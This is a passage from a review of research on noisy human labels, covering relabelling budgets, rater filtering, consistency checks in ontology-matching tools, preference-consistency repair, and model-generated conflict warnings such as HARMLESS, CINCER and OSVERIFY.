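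$$\frac{0.4^2}{\rho+1} = \frac{0.568^2}{\rho+3}$$

which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.97. Once an item costs about as much to prepare as to label, a majority of three is therefore as good value as single labels, and for more expensive items it is better.

Sheng and colleagues tested this choice on 12 data sets, flipping labels at random and training decision trees on the resulting data. When an item cost three times as much as a label and 40% of labels were wrong, a majority vote of five labels per item beat single labels on 11 data sets and tied on the other.

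Relabelling sometimes gave better results than labelling new examples, even when the new examples were free. In a mushroom-classification test where 40% of labels were wrong, collecting more labels for the same 100 examples worked better than labelling new ones. The simple formula predicts the opposite, because about 5,000 single labels at that error rate are equivalent to 200 correct ones, while relabelling 100 examples can yield at most 100. But the formula assumes a learner that averages out the noise, and a decision tree can keep splitting the data until it fits the wrong labels. When 20% of labels were wrong and there were only 50 starting examples, labelling new examples worked better, because even perfect labels on 50 mushrooms were not enough to learn the task well.

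Later results also depend on the learner and the noise. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to a standard set of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important as the noise increased. In their literature review, Dorner and Hardt cite a contrasting 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman, in which fine-tuned language models learned more from single labels on more examples when the label noise was realistic. They also cite a 2014 study by Lin and others, in which the benefit of relabelling varied with the subject and the learner's settings.

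An operator can merge repeated labels by majority vote or keep every distinct label and weight it. Sheng and colleagues compared the two methods. At a 40% error rate, keeping the distinct labels did at least as well as the majority vote and usually better, but at 20% it had no advantage. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which treating split votes as unanimous wasted part of their value.

The case for merging labels is stronger when the model can't represent the true pattern. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) construct ranking and classification problems in which learning from individual labels necessarily fails and learning from aggregated labels converges on the right answer. These constructed examples don't show how often the problem occurs, but they rule out the general claim that enough single labels can always replace a vote.

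Sheng and colleagues also found that the choice of items to relabel matters. Relabelling the items with the most evenly split votes did worse in the long run than relabelling everything in turn, because most of the extra labels went to a few contested items and none went to those on which the first labellers had agreed on the wrong answer. When labellers are wrong 40% of the time, three matching labels are wrong 23% of the time if both answers are equally common. A better rule, based on both the number of votes and the model's uncertainty, raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

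*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes another way to reduce the cost of repeated labelling. The method stops collecting labels for an image once the labellers' track records make the answer certain enough. In simulations, it labelled up to about 50% more images for the same budget.

### One label per test item

Dorner and Hardt's main result concerns how to build a test set that shows which of two classifiers is more accurate, given a fixed budget of noisy yes-or-no labels. They prove that, for a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many items gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. A numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of label accuracy, classifier accuracy and margin found no exception for small budgets.

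The proof requires that labellers are right more than half the time on every item and that their mistakes don't systematically favour the worse classifier. They might favour it if it had trained on part of the test set and learned the wrong labels there. When mistakes do favour the worse classifier, voting can correct a wrong ranking, while extra single labels only make the wrong ranking more certain.

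Single labels also understate a classifier's accuracy. If 30% of test labels are wrong at random, a classifier that is right 90% of the time will agree with only 66% of them. Taking the majority of three labels for each item raises agreement to about 73%. Dorner and Hardt accept that repeated labels may be better when the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking, or when unlabelled items are expensive. They also recommend collecting several labels on a small sample at the start, to check whether people understand the task the same way.

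Their theorem assumes that each item has one right answer. Where raters legitimately differ, a test may need many raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that on DICES, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item for one measure rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracked how each rater behaved across items. Spreading the budget across items may still be better for other purposes. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested predictions of how a whole panel would label an item. In all 15 settings tested, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it, significantly so in 14. The second extra label on an item was 32 to 38% as useful as the first.

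### Removing raters or contested items

An operator can also enforce consistency by dropping inconsistent people. Suppose half of the 3,000 judgements come from people who err 20% of the time and half from people who err 40% of the time. If the operator weights all the judgements equally, they are worth 480 clean ones. Dropping the worse half raises this to 540, because those judgements added more noise than signal. Keeping everyone but weighting their judgements by reliability gives 600. If the operator can identify the better group in advance and assign all 3,000 judgements to them, the value rises to 1,080.

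Dropping raters helps only if the consistency test identifies the less accurate ones. If the test is unrelated to accuracy, dropping half the raters leaves 1,500 labels with 30% errors, worth only 240. The result could be even worse if the test keeps people who are consistently wrong. The test can also remove a legitimate point of view, a risk illustrated by the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. Cruz and colleagues chose not to rate their users' reliability because the users were experts with a stake in the result, but said that a crowd of paid workers would need to be rated.

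Selecting the clearest items can produce a better model even though it leaves much of the data unused. Gao and colleagues did this by discarding error-prone close pairs, and Huang and colleagues by dropping estimated ties and re-estimating the other labels. These are the best arguments in this literature for training on high-agreement data, but both depend on the discarded items being less reliable than the rest. A model trained this way also sees few hard cases, and testing it only on clear items would not show what it had failed to learn.

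### Answers that must obey a rule

Logical rules can reduce the number of questions an expert has to answer, because a program can deduce some answers from others. They can also reveal mistakes without an answer key. Li and colleagues describe several rules that matching systems use. One allows each concept only one partner, and another forbids combinations of mappings that leave a concept with no possible members. A third, called conservativity, forbids mappings that imply new relations between concepts within either original ontology.

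A violation shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the mistake. Suppose an expert accepts both the bone and the artery as matches for Ethmoid. One of those two decisions is wrong. If the program deletes one mapping at random, it leaves no wrong decisions half the time and two the other half, so the average is still one. The F-measure even falls slightly on average, because a mapping with a 50% chance of being correct is worth keeping by that measure. To make the answers more accurate as well as consistent, the program needs evidence about which mapping to delete, such as a similarity score or the expert's answer to a further question.

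A consistency rule may not fit the case. If an ontology omits a true relation, the conservativity principle can rule out the correct mapping that would have revealed it. LogMap 2's rule for ambiguous pairs also did harm even when every answer was right. Some projects have to accept such losses because software that reasons over the combined ontologies can't work properly if they contain contradictions.

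### Repairing people's preferences

Decision analysts have tested whether consistency brings answers closer to what people want. In a common method, a person compares options two at a time and states how strongly she prefers one to the other. If she likes A twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, she should like A six times as much as C. If she says she likes A only twice as much as C, her answers are inconsistent.

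The usual test puts the ratios in a table and calculates its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, which equals the number of options $n$ if the answers are perfectly consistent. The *consistency ratio* is

$$CR = \frac{(\lambda_{\max}-n)/(n-1)}{RI}$$

where $RI$ is the average value of the numerator for random answers, 0.58 for three options. In this example $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 3.136, so the ratio is 11.7%. The conventional limit is 10%, and analysts would ask her to revise her answers or have software adjust them.

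Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, had 18 graduate students compare five compact cars, both overall and on their looks. Automatically removing the contradictions in their comparisons did not produce rankings that better represented their preferences.

Ishizaka and Antoniades's follow-up, *Are inconsistent decision better?*, had 62 participants and added a task with known answers. Participants compared ways of travelling to Gatwick airport and judged how close five British cities are to Portsmouth. Those whose inconsistency exceeded the 10% limit could revise their most inconsistent comparisons one at a time. They then saw three rankings, based on their original answers, their revised answers and an automatic correction, without knowing which was which.

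For travel, 12 people preferred the original ranking, 13 the revised one and 14 the automatic one, which is what chance would produce. For distances, 18 preferred the revised ranking, 12 the original and only 4 the automatic one. But the original was closest to the true distances for 18 people, the automatic one for 7 and the revised one for 6.

The results differ slightly when measured by average error. On a scale where the five cities' scores add up to 1, the average error was 0.047 for the original answers, 0.045 after people revised them and 0.070 after the automatic correction. The algorithm made the answers consistent partly by shrinking real differences between the cities. Southampton, the nearest city, should have scored 0.471, but the original answers gave it 0.423 and the automatic correction gave it 0.338. Participants avoided this problem when they revised their own answers, but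 the extra work barely improved their accuracy.

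## How conflict warnings work and whether they help

A *conflict warning* is a message that an answer contradicts another answer or a known rule. Ishizaka and Antoniades gave people such warnings when they asked them to revise their most inconsistent comparisons. Warnings take less of an expert's time than rechecking everything, because the expert reviews only the answers involved in a conflict. Whether they also improve the answers depends on which mistakes cause a conflict and on how the expert responds.

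### How a program detects a conflict

The simplest check uses a one-to-one rule. When an expert accepts the bone as a match for Ethmoid, the program records the match. If she later accepts the artery too, the program finds the earlier match and reports a conflict. The rule applies only to accepted matches, so a rejection never triggers a warning.

A program can also compare a new answer with what earlier answers imply. *A unified approach for aligning taxonomies and debugging taxonomies and their alignments* (Ivanova and Lambrix, 2013) presented RepOSE, a tool that matches ontologies and repairs errors in them. RepOSE lets a concept have several partners, but it keeps track of "is-a" relations, such as "a nasal bone is a bone". It stores each relation as an arrow from the narrower concept to the broader one. A chain of arrows from one concept to another implies an "is-a" relation between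 them. Suppose an expert has confirmed that a nasal bone is a viscerocranium bone (a bone of the face) and that a viscerocranium bone is a bone. If she then rejects "a nasal bone is a bone", she contradicts her earlier answers.

Other conflicts involve the logic of the vocabularies. One set of mappings that Ivanova and Lambrix examined equated "brain grey matter" in one ontology with "Brain White Matter" in the other. Combined with the ontologies' relations, this implied that the white matter of the cerebellum is a kind of grey matter. RepOSE shows the expert such implied relations and the chain that produced them, so she can reject the wrong conclusion and trace it to the mapping. Some vocabularies also state that two categories have no members in common. A *reasoner*, a program that derives logical consequences, can then find the contradiction without asking anyone, as in the earlier example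 where a Bronchoscopist would have been classified as a procedure.

In *skeptical learning*, a model trained on the expert's labels flags a new label if it confidently predicts a different one. Such a conflict is weaker evidence of a mistake than two answers that together break a valid rule. At least one of those two answers must be wrong, but a label that differs from the model's prediction may be correct.

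### What a program can do about a conflict

Li and colleagues compared eight matching tools that have a graphical interface. The table shows how six of them handle conflicts.

| Tool | What it checks | Response to a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| RepOSE | New judgements against one another and against earlier ones | Shows an error message and refuses the new judgements |
| SAMBO | Logical contradictions, if the user includes a reasoner | Reports the conflict and asks the user to judge again |
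| AML | Rival mappings and logical contradictions | Shows the conflicting mappings and can ask the user to judge again |
| LogMap | Rival mappings and logical contradictions | Shows the conflicting mappings, then decides them automatically from the user's answer |
| CogZ | Clashing names, broken references and similar faults | Resolves the conflict automatically |
| AlViz | Nothing | Accepts the answer |

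Tools for everyday editing also show error messages. The vocabulary editor VocBench may show one when users accept a mapping whose relation it can't add, according to its manual page *Alignment Validation*. Users can change the relation, for example from "equal" to "narrower than".

An expert can't ignore a refusal the way she can ignore a message, but refusing favours whichever answer came first. Suppose the expert has confirmed that a nasal bone is a viscerocranium bone but has mistakenly rejected "a nasal bone is a bone". RepOSE then won't let her add the true relation "a viscerocranium bone is a bone", because it would imply the one she rejected. To add it, she has to realise that her earlier rejection was the mistake and withdraw it.

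LogMap's automatic decisions also give earlier answers more weight and can spread a mistake to other mappings. LogMap asks first about the mappings that conflict with others, so an expert makes some of her most consequential decisions before she is used to the program.

A warning is also useless if the expert doesn't understand it. A clinician who reads that a concept is "unsatisfiable" learns that something is wrong but not which of her answers to reconsider. RepOSE's chains are more helpful, but most of the tools explain a proposed mapping only with a similarity score or a colour.

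### Two rivals and a 30% error rate

Suppose a program proposes two mappings under the constraint that exactly one is correct. A validator judges them separately, with an independent 30% chance of error on each.

| Correct mapping | Wrong mapping | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | 49% | Coherent and right |
| Accepts | Accepts | 21% | Contradictory |
| Rejects | Rejects | 21% | Contradictory |
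| Rejects | Accepts | 9% | Coherent but wrong |

The expert makes at least one mistake in 51% of cases, and her answers contradict each other in 42%. A warning therefore reveals about four-fifths of the cases that contain a mistake. In the remaining 9% of cases, both answers are wrong but consistent with each other, so there is no warning. A program that checks only that at most one mapping is correct would report a conflict in just 21% of cases, because it would allow her to reject both.

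Now suppose the program responds to every conflict by asking both questions again, and the validator judges them afresh each time. The process ends when her answers are coherent, and they are then right with probability

$$\frac{(1-e)^2}{(1-e)^2+e^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09} \approx 84\%$$

This takes 1/0.58, or about 1.7, rounds on average. The table shows the results for other error rates.

| Error rate | Right at once | Contradictory | Coherent but wrong | Right after asking until coherent | Average rounds |
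|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 99% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 40% | 36% | 48% | 16% | 69% | 1.9 |

The method works well because rejecting one of two rival mappings amounts to voting for the other. Two contradictory answers cancel out, and two coherent ones put one mapping ahead by two votes. The program in effect keeps collecting votes until one mapping leads by two, so it asks extra questions only where the votes are evenly split. At a 30% error rate, it needs about 3.4 answers per pair. A best-of-five vote is about as accurate but takes 3.9 answers on average, even if it stops as soon as one side has three.

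All of this assumes that validators can change their answers. Asking again does not help a validator that always repeats the same answers, like the OAEI's simulated one, which stays in the 42%.

A program could force her to settle the conflict by refusing the second answer if it contradicts the first. Her final choice would then be right 70% of the time, the same as if she had judged only one of the mappings. In half of the conflicts, she would be changing a correct answer to fit an earlier mistake. The average number of wrong decisions per pair is 0.6 both before and after the warning, so her answers become consistent but no more accurate. The operator also loses the contradiction that revealed a problem.

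Showing the rivals side by side avoids the contradiction. Li and colleagues argue that it also reduces mistakes, because the validator makes one decision with more information. This is plausible for cases like Ethmoid, where seeing the bone next to the artery makes the answer obvious. They acknowledge that their simulated validators couldn't test this, because a program that looks up answers doesn't benefit from seeing more. In the example, a validator who chooses between the two would need to err less than 16% of the time to do as well as one who answers separately until she is coherent. Her mistakes would also be harder to detect, because a single choice can't contradict itself.

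Grouping can also tempt developers to ask validators about too many mappings. The OAEI counts a group of rival mappings as one request, so in 2018 LogMap could ask about almost twice as many mappings on the Anatomy data as in 2015, with only 388 requests. Li and colleagues warn against using groups to make people check nearly everything, and note that working memory typically holds only two to four items.

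Even if a program leaves conflicts unresolved, it can use them to estimate how reliable a validator is. In the example, answers conflict with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a program that finds conflicts in 42% of such pairs can infer an error rate $e$ of 30% without an answer key, assuming the validator does better than guessing. The estimate is too low if one misunderstanding makes both answers wrong. Li and colleagues recommend asking about related mappings to decide how much to trust a validator, and found only one system, ALIN, that does so.

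### What the RepOSE experiments measured

Li and colleagues state that warnings about contradictory judgements can prevent some errors, and cite Ivanova and Lambrix. Ivanova and Lambrix described the feature but did not measure whether it reduced errors.

Ivanova and Lambrix explain in the extended version of their paper that RepOSE checks for contradictions when the user finishes judging a group of relations, and shows a message if it refuses them. They don't mention the message in the conference version, which they ask others to cite. There they say only that RepOSE stores rejected mappings for "conflict checking/prevention", among other purposes.

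Neither version tests the check. Ivanova and Lambrix used the mouse and human anatomy ontologies, for which RepOSE proposed 1,384 mappings. They accepted the 1,233 that were in the OAEI's reference, and Ivanova judged the other 151 by hand with help from two domain experts. The three experiments showed that matching ontologies and repairing them work better together than separately. None of them compared RepOSE with and without the warning, counted the validator's mistakes or recorded how often conflicts occurred.

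In their experiments, Ivanova and Lambrix accepted the mappings and then looked for relations within each ontology that followed from the combined network but not from that ontology alone. They found 446 non-redundant ones and judged 390 of them to be true relations that the ontologies had omitted. The conservativity principle described in the previous section forbids mappings that create such new relations. If a program had warned about every violation, 87% of its warnings would have been false alarms.

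The other 56 relations were false, like the claim that an upper jaw is a kind of jaw (it is part of one). To eliminate them, Ivanova and Lambrix removed 47 relations from the ontologies and only nine mappings. On these data, a program that always deleted a mapping would often have deleted a correct one, though some repair methods assume that the ontologies are more reliable than the mappings. The nine mappings had already passed as correct, and checking their consequences showed that they were wrong.

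The experiment by Ishizaka and Antoniades comes closer to testing warnings on people, but participants who revised their answers barely became more accurate.

### Rechecking the answers that a model doubts

The clearest evidence for targeted rechecking comes from software security. In *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning*, Yu, Theisen and colleagues (2018) simulated a search for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's source code, where 271 of the 28,750 files had known vulnerabilities. Their tool, HARMLESS, trains a classifier on the files reviewers have already inspected and uses it to suggest which to inspect next. To correct human errors, it also has a method called DISPUTE, which selects inspected files whose labels look suspicious and has someone recheck them.

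The simulated reviewers missed between 10 and 50% of the vulnerabilities they came across. An earlier estimate found that people miss 47% of ordinary defects, so this range is realistic if they miss vulnerabilities about as often. At a 50% miss rate, HARMLESS rechecked half of the inspected files, which contained 96% of the missed vulnerabilities. A random half would have contained about 50%.

The 96% is best understood as the share of missed vulnerabilities that got another inspection, in which the next reviewer could miss them again. The abstract describes them as vulnerabilities that HARMLESS could "detect", but if reviewers had found 96% of what they first missed, they would have ended up with 98% of the vulnerabilities in the files they inspected. The reported figure is 85%. Two inspections per file would find only 75%, so some files must have had at least three.

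Yu and colleagues compare HARMLESS with one or two engineers who read every file. The last row of the table, for two engineers who read only the files HARMLESS selects, is an estimate based on their figures.

| Method | Inspections | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer reads every file | 28,750 | 50% |
| Two engineers read every file | 57,500 | 75% |
| HARMLESS with targeted rechecks | 11,230 | 81% |
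| Two engineers read each file that HARMLESS selects | about 12,100 | about 71% |

HARMLESS finds more vulnerabilities than full double review with a fifth of the inspections. Most of that reduction comes from skipping files that are unlikely to be vulnerable, not from correcting errors. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the rechecks. Targeted rechecks find about ten percentage points more of the vulnerabilities than checking everything twice, with slightly less work.

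The simulation favours rechecking in two ways. The simulated reviewers missed vulnerabilities at random, so a second look had a fair chance of finding them, whereas real reviewers may all overlook the same subtle flaw. The simulated reviewers also never reported a vulnerability that wasn't there, so an unnecessary recheck could waste time but not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Yu and colleagues caution that they have not shown that tools like HARMLESS reduce vulnerabilities in real projects.

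### When the warning is wrong

A false alarm can do harm with real people, because they may change a right answer after a warning. Suppose a validator gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and a model flags 80% of her wrong answers and 10% of her right ones. She corrects 60% of the flagged wrong answers and changes 10% of the flagged right ones. These rates are invented, but they show how the value of the same warnings depends on the person who receives them.

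| Her error rate | Wrong answers questioned | Right answers questioned | Net reduction in errors | Net reduction if she always gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 88 | 80 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 39 | −10 |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 0 | −82 |

The warnings help the weakest validator most. For the one who errs only 2% of the time, they are worthless, because she spoils as many right answers as she corrects wrong ones. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the warnings concern wrong answers, and she changes wrong answers with probability $f$ and right ones with probability $c$, the warnings reduce errors only if

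$$\pi f > (1-\pi)\,c$$

The last column shows what happens if she always defers to the model, so that $f$ and $c$ are both 1. Warnings then help only if more than half of them are justified. Deferring would add 82 errors to the best validator's original 20.

A validator may also ignore warnings. If she ignores a random half of them, the gains and losses from warnings both halve. But at a 2% error rate, 86% of the warnings are false alarms, so she may reasonably conclude that none are worth reading and miss the justified ones too.

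Experts may well defer to a conflict warning even when it is wrong. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues described earlier, people who saw a model's suggested answers did much worse on the questions the model got wrong. Jain and colleagues found that reviewers relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw evidence without the AI's verdict. Both studies tested advice rather than warnings about answers people had already given, but they suggest that a warning should show the reason for the doubt and leave the conclusion to the expert.

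*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) introduces a form of skeptical learning for cases where the model's prediction conflicts with an expert's new label because of her own earlier mistake. Suppose she once labelled a handwritten 7 as a 1, and now labels a similar 7 correctly. The model, trained on the earlier label, predicts a 1, and a warning prompts her to reconsider. If she changes the new label to 1, the data contain two errors instead of one, and the model becomes more confident in the wrong pattern.

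A method called CINCER shows the annotator the new example alongside a "counter-example", the training example that most strongly supports the model's prediction that the new label may be wrong. The annotator can relabel either example or both, and so can correct an earlier mistake that a simple "are you sure?" wouldn't reveal. CINCER chooses the counter-example using an approximation based on the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in its parameters. This approximation consistently outperformed more complex alternatives in the experiments. But that comparison only tested ways of choosing the counter-example, so it doesn't establish how often people would change a correct label after seeing one.

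### Pointing to a specific mistake

A warning can also name the suspected mistake, which may be easier to judge than the whole answer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with language models as the judges. Its system, OSVERIFY, checks AI-written solutions to mathematical problems before an expert reads them. One component divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. Another classifies each suspected error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.

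On research-level problems, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an AUC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one suspected error at a time (guessing would score 0.5). The separate judging step is essential because a component that searches hard for errors also produces many false alarms.

OSVERIFY rejects a solution if it confirms even one serious error, and the expert sees only the solutions that pass. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid solutions that it may reject. On a set of competition problems, with this limit at 5%, repeated voting by the same model removed 38% of the invalid solutions and OSVERIFY removed 70%. After the component that judges the errors was trained further, OSVERIFY removed 90%.

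The saving for the expert depends on how rare valid solutions are. If a share $p$ of the solutions are valid, and the filter removes a share $t$ of the invalid ones and a share $m$ of the valid ones, she has to read

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{p(1-m)}$$

solutions for each valid one that she receives. If one solution in ten is valid and the filter loses 5% of them, she reads 6.8 solutions per valid one with voting, 3.8 with OSVERIFY and 2.0 with the trained version.

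OSVERIFY also found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and some researchers confirmed errors it identified in their published papers. It can therefore alert experts to mistakes they have overlooked, but these results don't show how many false alarms experts would have to read for each real mistake.

The higher AUC is also a result about language models, and human reviewers might respond differently. A precise, plausible objection gives an expert something to check, but it could also persuade her to reject a valid solution. When OSVERIFY itself rejects a valid solution, the expert never sees it and can't object. Nie and colleagues don't address how to guarantee the 5% limit on new problems, though they suggest setting the threshold on a small sample first.
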